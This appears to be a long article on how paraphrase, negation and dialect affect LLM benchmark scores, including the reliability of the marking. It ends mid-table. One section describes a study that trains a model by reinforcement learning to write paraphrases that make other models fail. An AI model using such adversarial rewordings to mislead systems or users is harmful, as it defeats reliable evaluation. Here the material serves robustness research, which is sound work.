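A model that is right nine times out of ten can have a strict accuracy of 53% with six wordings and 31% with eleven, even though the model is no worse. Strict accuracy therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of wordings, and two models' strict accuracies are comparable only if both models answered the same set of wordings.

A model's answers to different wordings of a question are not independent. If a model knew 90% of the answers and gave them however the question was phrased, its average and strict accuracy would both stay at 90% for any number of wordings. GPT-4.1 falls between full independence and full consistency. Its average accuracy on TruthfulQA was 73.7%. If its answers had been independent, two wordings would have been enough to lower its strict accuracy to 54%. Its strict accuracy was 58.5% even with more than two wordings, so its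 errors cluster on certain questions.

Faghih and colleagues interpret any-wording accuracy as an estimate of what a model knows, including what it fails to produce when a question is worded unfavourably. They assume that free-form answers are hard to guess. This is convincing for names, dates and long calculations, but much less so for questions with only a few plausible answers, and it is wrong for multiple choice. A model that guesses at random among four options, independently for each of six wordings, will be right at least once on 82% of the questions. A paraphrase can also contain a hint that the original lacked. Any-wording accuracy is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the model's knowledge under these wordings. The gap between it and accuracy on the original wording also motivates a fix in which the model first paraphrases the question itself.

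### Lower scores but similar rankings

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases for each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and the science test ARC-Challenge. The researchers left the four answer options and their order unchanged, and gave all versions to 34 models.

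On average, a model chose the same option for all six wordings of a question about 70% to 85% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

To see how this affects a benchmark score, the researchers simulated 1,000 versions of each test, picking one of the six wordings at random for every question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original test than on the typical simulated version, five scored about the same and one scored lower. These counts show the direction of the change but not its size. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, the simulated scores lie close together, so even a small drop is enough to place a model among the 28.

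Rewording the questions hardly changed the models' rankings. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the number of pairs of models in the same order, subtracting the number in the opposite order, and dividing by the total number of pairs. It was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of the pairs kept their order (ignoring ties). However, average accuracy in this group ranged from 24% to 87%, and rewording will rarely reverse the order of two models that far apart. The high tau is therefore not a reliable guide for choosing between two models that are a point apart.

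Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the more accurate ones were less consistent, with a correlation of −0.51. Four of the weakest models had exactly the same scores as each other on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as we would expect if each always picked the same option.

### Paraphrases that are meant to cause errors

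These two studies use ordinary paraphrases that weren't selected for their effect on the model. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small language model to write paraphrases that make other models fail.

The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and learns from a numerical reward for each one. In the first stage, a paraphrase earned points only if a judge model rated it as keeping the original meaning. It then earned one point, plus up to about one more for differing from the other attempts. In the second stage, the researchers added a question-answering model and used only questions it had answered correctly in their original wording. A paraphrase earned its first-stage points only if this model answered it incorrectly, and it then earned one or two more depending on how wrong the answer was.

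They then tested the paraphrases on other models, again using only questions that each model had originally answered correctly. The table shows the percentage of these questions that a model got wrong when given one paraphrase, and the percentage it got wrong for at least one of five paraphrases. Paraphrases count only if the judge model decided that they kept the original question's meaning.

| Model | SimpleQuestions, one | SimpleQuestions, any of five | TruthfulQA, one | TruthfulQA, any of five |
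|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 73.7 | 45.5 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 41.7 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 9.9 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 14.6 |

GPT-5 was much more robust than the other models. Across three factual benchmarks and two versions of the paraphrasing model, a single paraphrase made it fail on 4.5% to 9.9% of the questions, and at least one of five paraphrases made it fail on 11.9% to 26.0%.

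These rates differ from a drop in accuracy because the test leaves out questions that the model got wrong at first. It counts answers that change from right to wrong when a question is rephrased, but not answers that change from wrong to right. A model that is unsure of many answers and gets different questions right in different wordings would have a high failure rate here even if its average accuracy never changed.

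It is also unclear how much the training contributed. When Qwen2.5-7B answered TruthfulQA questions, paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training, caused more errors than the trained model's with one attempt (50.8% against 45.5%) and nearly as many with five (84.5% against 85.8%). Both models received the same instruction to write paraphrases that expose weaknesses, with double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language as suggestions. A capable model that follows such an instruction is already searching for failures. Double negatives also test how a model processes negation, so evaluators who want a pure paraphrase slice should leave them out.

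Evaluators can use ordinary paraphrases to estimate how often users will get a worse answer because of how they happened to phrase their question. With searched paraphrases, they estimate how easily someone looking for a wording that fails can find one. They should not put a failure rate from searched paraphrases next to an ordinary accuracy figure as though both described normal use.

Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on these paraphrases together with the correct answers. On new paraphrases of SimpleQuestions written by the same paraphrasing model, Qwen3-8B's strict accuracy rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while its any-wording accuracy fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. Qwen3-8B became more consistent but showed no sign of having learned more facts.

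### How much of the effect comes from the marking

A serious objection to much of this research is that a model may give the right answer in a form the marking software does not recognise, and changing the prompt can make this more or less likely. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flaw or Artifact?* with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 versions of the instructions, which differed in wording and in format, such as whether the options had letters or numbers.

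They marked the same benchmarks in two ways, using either fixed rules, such as comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, or another language model that judged whether the answer matched the correct one. With fixed rules, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge model, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge model also made the rankings of four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between instruction versions from 0.30 to 0.92. The two methods gave similar results on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the fixed rules recognised equivalent expressions, so the problem is poorly designed rules rather than the use of fixed rules in general.

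This explains a large part of the spread in average scores, but not all of the changes in individual answers. People also marked a sample of 300 questions, each answered under all 12 versions of the instructions. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, correctness still depended on the instructions. On the difficult science benchmark GPQA, it did so for 48% of the questions.

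The study also changed the instructions, not the questions, so it does not directly test paraphrased questions. The objection applies to the other studies to different degrees.

This objection hardly applies to Faghih and colleagues, who let the models answer freely, used several judges for factual answers, and treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. It applies more to Lunardi and colleagues, who took the single most probable next piece of text as the model's choice, so a model would have lost marks whenever that piece was not a number. This may be why Llama 3 8B scored only 31% on the benchmark HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. The instructions were the same for every wording, so the problem should lower the original and paraphrased scores alike, unless the wording of the question also affects the form of the answer. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the objection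 applies most to the benchmark PopQA, where the software required an exact match.

### How much comes from altered meaning

It is harder to rule out that the paraphrases changed the meaning of the questions. Lunardi and colleagues did not check them by hand. They point out that average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, which suggests that neither was systematically worse. However, both could include the same proportion of faulty paraphrases.

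Yu and colleagues had people check 500 pairs. The annotators accepted 83% of single paraphrases on TruthfulQA, while the judge model had accepted 87.5%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the annotators saw only a sample. Still, the difference of about four points is considerable compared with GPT-5's failure rate of 6.2% on the same benchmark, and some of those failures may be reasonable answers to a question whose meaning had changed.

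Faghih and colleagues provide the best test, because they repeated the GSM8K experiment with a stricter filter. They kept a paraphrase only if GPT-5 also agreed that it had the same meaning. Agreement with the human annotators rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The mismatch rates, in per cent, changed as follows:

| Model | First filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66 | 1.35 |
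| GPT-4.1 | 3.09 | 1.98 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.68 | 13.10 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.70 | 18.78 |

The researchers conclude that the instability does not come from loose filtering. That is true of the weaker models. For the three strongest models in this table, however, the stricter filter removed between a quarter and a half of the mismatch. (The average number of paraphrases also fell, from 8.44 to 7.30, which could account for a little of this.)

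The average scores on GSM8K also suggest that faulty paraphrases lowered accuracy. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 percentage points, although their accuracy on the original wording ranged from 62.7% to 94.9%. Faulty paraphrases would produce a fairly even loss like this one, because no model can answer them as intended. If paraphrasing exposed a weakness in the models, we might expect the strongest to lose much less than the weakest.

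Altered meaning is a poorer explanation on TruthfulQA, since annotators agreed with the software on 98% of the pairs. The mismatch rate is also somewhat protected from faulty paraphrases, because one rarely changes the majority vote. Under strict accuracy, a single faulty paraphrase is enough to fail a question, so evaluators who report that measure need to check meaning most carefully.

### Memorised wording

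Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers may have been in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. A model may then recognise the exact wording and repeat the answer without being able to work it out. A paraphrase changes the wording, so a drop in accuracy on paraphrased questions could be a sign of memorisation.

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, suggests this explanation for the results of two models with 7 billion parameters, one from Mistral and one from the Qwen family. Each model answered about 600 ARC questions, and its accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points when the other model had paraphrased them. But Navarro Carranza did not check whether the questions were in the training data, and also found two problems that could each produce the same drop. Some paraphrases had added or left out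 information, and some errors seemed to come from the strict answer format.

Faghih and colleagues argue that memorisation is not the only cause, because models often fail on the original wording and succeed on a paraphrase. Memorising the original cannot explain those cases, but it could still explain some of the failures on paraphrases of questions the model had answered correctly.

If memorisation affects scores, paraphrasing should lower them more on older benchmarks, which have had more time to get into training data. Lunardi and colleagues found a weak correlation in this direction (−0.33) between a benchmark's release date and the number of models that did worse on its paraphrases. With only six benchmarks, the result was not statistically significant.

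A drop in score after rephrasing is stronger evidence that a model memorised the wording of public questions if the same drop does not appear on new questions. For this comparison, the new questions need to be written after the model's training data was collected, match the public ones in kind and difficulty, and be paraphrased by the same method. If both sets show the same drop, the paraphrases are probably harder or faulty, or the model is sensitive to wording in general. Even a difference between the sets would not be conclusive, since it is hard to write new questions that match the old ones in every other respect.

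A model whose score does not drop may still have memorised the benchmark. In both multiple-choice studies, the answer options kept their original wording, so a model that had memorised the benchmark could recognise a question from its options. A model that has seen a question many times may also recognise a paraphrase of it.

### Results for newer models

Most of the models in these studies are several generations old. *Brittlebench* (2026) includes two more recent ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and tests them on six multiple-choice benchmarks with changes that range from extra spaces and typing errors to paraphrases. The average drop for each category of change was between 0.4 and 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, and between 0.8 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5's 9.3-point drop. Three kinds of paraphrase had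 rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89, which again suggests fairly stable rankings.

There appear to be no published paraphrase results yet for frontier models released in 2026. The closest is *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests GPT-5.4 with typing errors. The model scored about 91% on clean text, and in its reasoning mode it lost an average of 14.7 points when the questions contained keyboard mistakes. That is a large drop for a strong model, but it does not show how the model handles paraphrases, which change the wording without corrupting the text.

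## Testing negated questions

A model passes a paraphrase test if it gives the same correct answer to every version of a question, but negating the question changes which answer is correct. For example, a model that correctly answers "the dolphin" when asked which animal is a mammal is wrong if it repeats that answer when asked which animal is not a mammal.

Negation is too common to treat as a special case. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites counts in which negation appeared in more than a quarter of sentences in books and conversations, and in about 9% of sentences in Wikipedia.

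### Cue and scope

Besides its cue, such as "not" or "un-", a negation has a scope, which is the part of the sentence that the cue applies to. Tan and Blanco work with 214 English cues of three kinds:

| Kind of cue | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a word (affixal) | 167 | unable, careless, impossible |
| Single word | 36 | not, without, forbid |
| Several words | 11 | no longer, rather than |

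Software can find negation cues by searching for each entry in a list. Searching for prefixes instead gives false matches, because a search for the negating "a-" in "atypical" also matches "attention". Searching only for "not" misses most of the cues on the list.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word "not", so evaluators should give separate results for each kind of negation cue. The number of cues does not determine a sentence's meaning. "Do not fail to answer" contains two negative expressions and means "answer", while in some dialects two negatives express a single negation.

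Scope is harder for software to identify. Suppose a list contains a dolphin, a shark and a cow:

| Question | What "not" applies to | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal on the list is not a mammal? | Being a mammal | The shark |
| Which mammal on the list does not live in the sea? | Living in the sea | The cow |
| Which animal on the list is not a mammal that lives in the sea? | The whole description | The shark or the cow |

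The third question has two correct answers because an animal can fail to fit the description in two ways. An answer key that lists only one of these answers would mark the other wrong.

In some sentences, the scope of the negation is ambiguous. "All of these animals are not mammals" can mean that none of them is a mammal or that at least one is not. If the animals are a dolphin and a shark, the first reading is false and the second is true, so the question of whether the sentence is true has no single right answer. Evaluators should discard or rewrite such items.

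Negation can also turn a question with one correct answer into a question with thousands. "What is the capital of Spain?" has one answer, but Paris, Lisbon and every other foreign city are correct answers to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Strictly speaking, so is anything that isn't a city. An evaluator cannot list all of these in an answer key, so they have to check that the model avoided "Madrid" and named a city.

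### Choices in building the test

In a paired test, evaluators usually count only the pairs in which the model answered the original correctly, because a model that classifies sharks as mammals will get the negated question wrong because of that error rather than the negation. But this scores each model on its own set of questions, so evaluators should also report its accuracy on the originals.

If a question has two options, a model that ignores the "not" gives the same answer to the original and negated versions, so it gets the negated version right only when it gets the original wrong. A model that scores 90% on the originals would therefore score 10% on the negated versions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Free-answer questions remove the help that options give, but they are also easier in one respect, because almost any change of answer is correct.

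A model that tends to answer "no" to yes/no questions can appear to understand negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* guards against this in its main comparison by including prompts without negation, some with the correct answer "yes" and others with "no".

The negation can also be in the text the model reads rather than in the question. Tan and Blanco give the sentence "John wasn't famous prior to his TV appearance", which implies that the appearance made him famous. A model needs this implication to answer "How did John become famous?", although the question contains no negation. Answering questions like this is closer to reading a contract or a medical record. These questions take longer to write because someone has to work out what the negated sentence implies.

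Finally, evaluators with access to a model's probabilities can measure whether the "not" changes them. Suppose a model gives "the dolphin" a probability of 95% and "the shark" 5% on the original question, and 60% and 40% on the negated one. Its answer to the negated question is still wrong, but the negation shifted the probabilities toward the right answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) measured both accuracy and this shift by comparing the scores that models gave to two candidate answers. Most models were almost always right on the positive prompts, and all were significantly worse on the negated ones. But their scores consistently moved in the right direction, so negation can affect a model's scores even when its answer is wrong.

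### The older benchmarks

In 2020, Kassner and Schütze tested early models with fill-in-the-blank sentences. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as showing that these models often fail to distinguish a statement from its negation. A model with this weakness would complete both "A dolphin is a ..." and "A dolphin is not a ..." with "mammal".

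CondaQA (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) puts the negation in a passage and asks about its consequences. It groups each passage with edited versions that paraphrase the negation, change its scope or remove it, so the same question may need different answers. Group consistency is the share of groups in which the model gets every version right. Tan and Blanco list these results for models that had trained on the benchmark's own examples:

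| Model | Accuracy | Group consistency |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 46.3% | 2.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1% | 13.6% |
| UnifiedQA-v2-large | 66.7% | 30.2% |

BERT answered nearly half of the questions correctly but almost never got every question in a group right. As with strict accuracy, some of this gap arises because a group is harder to get right than a single question. However, BERT's consistency was 44.2% across the original and its paraphrase, and only 14.8% across the original and the version with a different scope, where the edit could change the answer.

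*Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) introduced NeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with negation. Its title refers to the usual pattern, in which larger models score higher. That year, Truong and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, larger models did no better than smaller ones, or did worse, and only training to follow instructions eased the problem.

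It may seem strange that a more capable model should do worse, but simple arithmetic can produce this result. Let a be a model's accuracy on the original two-option questions, and s the share of negated questions on which it takes account of the "not". If the two are independent, then

negated accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a)

The first part covers questions where the model takes the "not" into account and has the facts right. The second covers questions where it ignores the "not" and answers correctly only because it also has the facts wrong.

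| Share of "not"s the model uses | Negated accuracy if a = 60% | Negated accuracy if a = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 56% | 74% |

If a model ignores more than half of the negations, learning more facts lowers its score on negated questions. A score that stays flat or falls as models get larger can therefore mean that larger models have learned more facts but handle negation the same way. Evaluators can tell whether this has happened only if they also report accuracy on the original questions.

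A fourth benchmark, by García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), contains about 400,000 sentences. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites it as confirming that language models rely on superficial cues.

### Eight recent models often repeat the original answer

The largest recent test uses free answers. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions from six existing benchmarks:

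- PopQA and RippleEdits, which test facts
- PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds, which require reasoning about people and relationships in invented worlds or about renamed entities
- GQA and PTR, which ask about images

Software then inserted one of four cues: "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of India?" became questions such as "What isn't the capital of India?" and "What is by no means the capital of India?" RippleEdits instead uses sentences to complete, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ...".

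The rules place the negation cue in the part of the question that asks for the answer. In "Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne?", "not" negates "influence", and the phrase that identifies the field is unchanged.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna checked whether each negated question was grammatical, had one clear interpretation, and negated the whole original statement. It rejected 17% of the 126,756 pairs, which left 105,048. Most rejected pairs failed the third condition, and 84% of those involved "never", because it adds a reference to time. For example, a former capital is a correct answer to "What is not the capital?" but a wrong answer to "What has never been the capital?"

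The researchers tested eight models on the 52,743 pairs they had set aside for testing. Each model answered the original and the negated question separately, and GPT-5.6 Luna marked the answers in three steps:

1. Is the answer to the original question correct? If not, the pair drops out.
2. Does the answer to the negated question have the same meaning as the model's first answer? The share of pairs in which it does not is the answer change rate.
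3. If the answer changed, is the new one the right kind of thing, such as a city?

| Model | Answer change rate, all benchmarks | Answer change rate, four text benchmarks | Accuracy on originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% | 56.5% | 44.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 54.8% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.9% | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 42.4% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4% | 45.5% | 41.9% |
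| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% | 39.1% | 32.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | (text only) | 46.0% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | (text only) | 28.9% | 39.3% |

Even the best model repeated its original answer in 37.4% of the cases where that answer had been correct, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 71.1%. When models did change their answer, they named the right kind of thing between 87.2% and 97.8% of the time.

OLMo and Llama cannot process images, so their averages cover only the four text benchmarks. OLMo, a small open model, changed its answer more often on those four than GPT-5.6 Luna did, although OLMo was much less accurate on the original questions. In the Gemma family, the rate of changed answers rose with model size, from 39.1% to 47.4% to 62.6%. This differs from the flat or falling trend in the older results, but it is based on only three models.

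The rate also depends heavily on the source of the question. It ranged from 24.5% to 42.9% on SynthWorlds and from 46.3% to 77.5% on GQA.

When a question was negated, models repeated their original answer more often if they had been more confident in it. For the six open models, confidence was the average log probability that a model gave to each token of its original answer. The strength and shape of the relationship differed from model to model, but the result still counts against the expectation that a model handles negation best where it knows the facts best.

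Each model also had favourite answers to negated questions. For example, a model that tends to say "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a country would be right for Spain but wrong for France. Yoon and colleagues compared cases where the correct answer to the original question was a favourite with cases where it was not. The answer change rate was lower for favourites in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark. For Gemma 3 12B, it was 34.2% for favourites and 53.2% for other answers. Yoon and colleagues trace this pattern to the models' internal calculations, which suppress the original answer and promote a preferred alternative.

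GPT-5.6 Luna was the filter, the judge and one of the tested models, but its marking looks reliable. Three of the researchers marked 240 of Gemma 3 12B's answer pairs themselves, and their majority verdict on whether an answer was a repeat matched Luna's in 98% of the applicable cases.

However, the third step does not check whether the new answer is correct. If somebody is both a footballer and a coach, a model that changes its answer from "footballer" to "coach" is still wrong. The researchers excluded PhantomWiki questions with several correct answers for this reason. On the other benchmarks, the answer change rate may slightly overstate how often the models were right.

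### Are the questions too odd?

A more serious objection is that people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", because they have little reason to want the name of a city that isn't the capital. Someone who received this question in a message might assume the "not" was a mistake and reply "Madrid". If models do the same, a low answer change rate reflects a guess about what the user meant.

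The study does not rule this out. Its instructions told GPT-5.6 Luna to judge whether a question was grammatical, not whether it was natural, and not to reject questions for being unusual. The three researchers who checked a sample of 240 questions applied the same criteria and did not answer the questions. Yoon and colleagues report no human answers to the negated questions. They also do not report the tested models' instructions, so it is unclear whether the models were told that the negation was deliberate. Nor do they say whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned step by step before answering, which might have changed the results considerably.

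Some of the results suggest that a presumed slip is not the whole explanation. "Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne?" is a fairly ordinary question, yet the models had some of their lowest rates on SynthWorlds, the benchmark it comes from. "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" is at least as odd as the question about Spain, but five of the six models that can process images changed their answer more often on GQA, which contains it, than on PopQA. The favourite answers are also hard to explain this way, because someone who assumes a slip would disregard the "not" whatever the alternatives were. (Favourites may also be answers that the model is especially confident in, so this argument is weaker than it looks.)

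The link with confidence fits both explanations. A model that strongly favours "Madrid" may fail to switch to another answer, and a reader who is sure of the answer has more reason to suspect a mistake in the question.

For now, the figures show how often these models act on a "not" that software has inserted into a question. They do not show how often the models misunderstand a negation that a user meant. Three additions to the test would help to separate the two:

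- Give the same questions to people who know nothing about the purpose of the test, and calculate their answer change rate.
- Run a second version with a sentence that says the negation is intentional. If the models then change nearly all their answers, they had probably assumed a slip.
- Include questions that people do ask in negated form, such as "Which of these medicines should I not take with alcohol?"

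### Judging what someone should not do

In instructions and advice, a negation often expresses a prohibition. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 ethical dilemmas to see whether they judge an action consistently when one statement recommends it and another prohibits it. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model sees either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and answers "agree" or "disagree". Each model answered every wording 30 times.

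A model that agrees with the first statement should disagree with the second. The researchers therefore counted two answers as endorsing the robbery: agreeing that he should do it and disagreeing that he should not. These are the shares of answers that counted as endorsements across all 14 dilemmas:

| Group of models | "Should" | "Should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
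| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The small models disagreed with 77% of the "should not" statements and 76% of the "should" statements, so they mostly disagreed whether or not the statement was negated. The 77% therefore doesn't show that they mistook prohibitions for recommendations.

Two trained annotators then read 198 responses, including the explanation after each decision. Of the 102 responses that the measure had counted as endorsements, 39 were not endorsements, and in 25 of those 39 the explanation opposed the action. The prompt did not define what the model was agreeing or disagreeing with, so a model that wrote "disagree" under "He should not rob the store" may have been expressing disapproval of the robbery.

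Based on the human coding, the researchers estimate that models endorsed the action in 34% of responses to "should" questions and 26% of responses to "should not" questions. These rates do not support the idea that prohibiting an action makes models favour it. However, in 13% of the responses the decision contradicted the explanation, so software that reads only the decision would act on the wrong one.

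*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* repeats the uncorrected 77% for open models, along with 100% for what it calls compound negation. The 100% comes from a longer wording that also adds a goal and a condition, so negation alone cannot account for it. A companion audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), covers 23 models and reports that some endorse an action 80% to 97% of the time when asked whether a person should not do it. The audit uses the same agree/disagree measure, so human coding might reduce these figures too.

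Using another language model to code the responses did not solve the problem. GPT-4o mini matched the human coding on 81% of responses, but it never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal. Evaluators who use an agree/disagree format should state exactly what the model is agreeing with and have people read a sample of the explanations.

Reasoning may make answers more consistent across wordings, though the evidence comes from one pair of models. For Grok 4.1, the largest difference in endorsement between any two of the four wordings averaged 47 points without reasoning and 20 points with it.

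### Following instructions that say what not to do

Elkins and Chun point out that judging a statement about a robber is a different task from obeying an instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) further distinguishes understanding a negative instruction from complying with it. A model told not to mention a word may understand the instruction and still use the word. An evaluator can test understanding by asking the model what the instruction allows, and can test compliance by checking the output with software.

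Zhan and colleagues tested compliance with a requirement that software can check exactly, the number of words in an answer. They wrote 100 short requests with targets of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and stated each target in six ways. Every model answered each version three times. All six instructions demand the same thing, so these are paraphrases in which some versions contain a negation, and the correct behaviour does not change. The main results cover 11 models, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

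| Instruction (N is the target) | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |

Negation doesn't consistently lower the score. The instructions in the last two rows each contain two negative expressions and score about as well as the positive instruction, although elsewhere in the table scores are about 10 points lower with negation and about 20 points lower with "avoid". The three highest scores all belong to instructions with the phrase "exactly N words".

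The researchers tried two more positive instructions on nine of the models. Compliance was 54.9% with the original positive wording and 48.2% with a longer one. It fell to 36.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", close to the 33.8% for the "avoid" instruction in the fourth row. A negated instruction usually also differs from the positive one in length and word order, so without positive controls like these, an evaluator would attribute the whole drop to the negation.

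The instructions were clear to people, so ambiguity does not explain the models' lower scores either. Five annotators judged whether each instruction required exactly N words, and at least 90% of their judgements were "yes" for every wording. They were unanimous about both the original positive instruction and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet the models' compliance with the second was 12.2 points lower. The test with capitals and shirts lacks this kind of human check, although the annotators here only had to interpret the instructions, not follow them.

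The wording also affected how the models ranked. With "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of model pairs swapped places compared with the positive instruction (excluding ties), and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth. Rankings were much more stable under ordinary paraphrases of questions, but the models in this test were closer in ability, and GPT-5.5 had its reasoning switched off.

When six models were required to use a certain keyword exactly once, compliance fell from 77.4% with the positive wording to 55.3% with direct negation and 44.3% with "avoid". Among seven models, the share of answers that left out the keyword rose from 22.8% with the positive wording to 58.9% with "avoid". The models may have made an error of scope, applying "avoid" to the keyword itself rather than to using it the wrong number of times.

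With a looser requirement of 8 to 12 words, the differences shrank. The success rate was 89.4% with the positive wording, 85.8% with direct negation and 80.6% with "avoid". When the task was to produce data in JSON, a strict machine-readable format, "avoid" did best, with 20.6% against 13.1% for the positive wording. Most answers to this task failed with every wording, so the result is weak evidence about negation, but it is another reason not to assume that negative instructions always do worse.

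Models may have a separate difficulty with prohibitions that go against their habits. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed over 99% of instructions that matched their usual way of writing code, and about 9 percentage points fewer of those that conflicted with it. The study suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because the second requires the model to suppress its habit, but did not test this explanation. A test could pair each prohibition with a positive instruction that rules out the same habit, with both instructions the same length and their key words in the same position.

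## Testing dialects

A dialect version of a question should have the same correct answer as the original, just as a paraphrase should. But whoever writes it has to know the dialect. If no speaker of the dialect would write the result, the test only shows how a model handles odd English.

Evaluators make dialect slices in three ways:

| Method | Main strength | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar rules | Cheap and repeatable, and can test one feature at a time | Vocabulary, turns of phrase, speakers' own spelling |
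| Rewriting by a language model | Can change words as well as grammar, in many dialects | Features that the model itself rarely uses |
| Writing by speakers | Grammar, vocabulary and phrasing occur together, as they do in real use | A way to tell these effects apart, and usually more than one dialect |

### How Multi-VALUE applies grammar rules

The best-known rule-based software comes from Ziems, Held and colleagues, who describe it in *Multi-VALUE* (2022). They started from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), in which linguists have recorded 235 grammatical features across 75 varieties and how common each feature is in each variety. Multi-VALUE has rules for 189 of these features and covers 50 dialects. It converts a Standard English sentence in five steps:

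1. **Analyse the sentence.** The software labels each word's part of speech and works out how the words relate, for example which noun is the subject.
2. **Look for a match.** Each rule applies to one structure. Colloquial Singapore English has a passive with "give", so its rule looks for passive sentences that name who did the action, such as "Tommy was beaten by Billy".
3. **Decide whether to apply the rule.** The software always applies a feature that eWAVE lists as obligatory in the dialect. It applies a moderately common feature 60% of the time and a rare one 30% of the time. It never applies a feature that is absent or undocumented.
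4. **Rewrite.** For the "give" passive, it takes the subject, adds "give", and then adds the person who did the action and the basic form of the verb. The result is "Tommy give Billy beat".
5. **Continue with the dialect's other rules.** A long sentence can end up with many changes.

The rules change grammar and are meant to preserve meaning, so evaluators can keep the original answer key.

Seventy-two speakers of ten dialects checked the rules by reviewing about 19,000 pairs of sentences and marking the changes that were ungrammatical in their own dialect. Ziems and colleagues report results for 92 rules. Speakers accepted the output of 74 of these more than 95% of the time, and the lowest acceptance rate for any rule was 81.8%.

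Speakers accepted whole questions less often than individual changes, because one bad change is enough to spoil a question. They accepted 82.7% of the converted questions in Chicano English, a variety spoken in Hispanic communities in the United States, but only 66.1% of those in Indian English, where the software makes more changes. The check also covered some dialects much better than others, since 29 of the 72 speakers spoke Chicano English and only one spoke urban AAE.

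Ziems and colleagues left out vocabulary because it does not follow general rules. They also point out that linguists may spell a spoken form differently from the people who use it, and that speakers use a feature more or less often depending on the situation. The software instead applies a feature at a fixed rate.

### Accuracy in six varieties

Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to convert three multiple-choice benchmarks into six varieties of English. The benchmarks were MMLU, BoolQ (yes/no questions that people typed into Google) and SciQ (science exam questions). The software changed only the questions and left the answer options and any accompanying passage in Standard English. The researchers tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini.

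The table shows accuracy in per cent, with all three models for BoolQ and GPT-4o mini for the other two benchmarks:

| Variety | BoolQ, Gemma 2B | BoolQ, Mistral 7B | BoolQ, GPT-4o mini | SciQ, GPT-4o mini | MMLU, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 71.3 | 85.4 | 87.7 | 97.7 | 71.5 |
| Chicano English | 72.0 | 84.5 | 87.2 | 97.6 | 65.4 |
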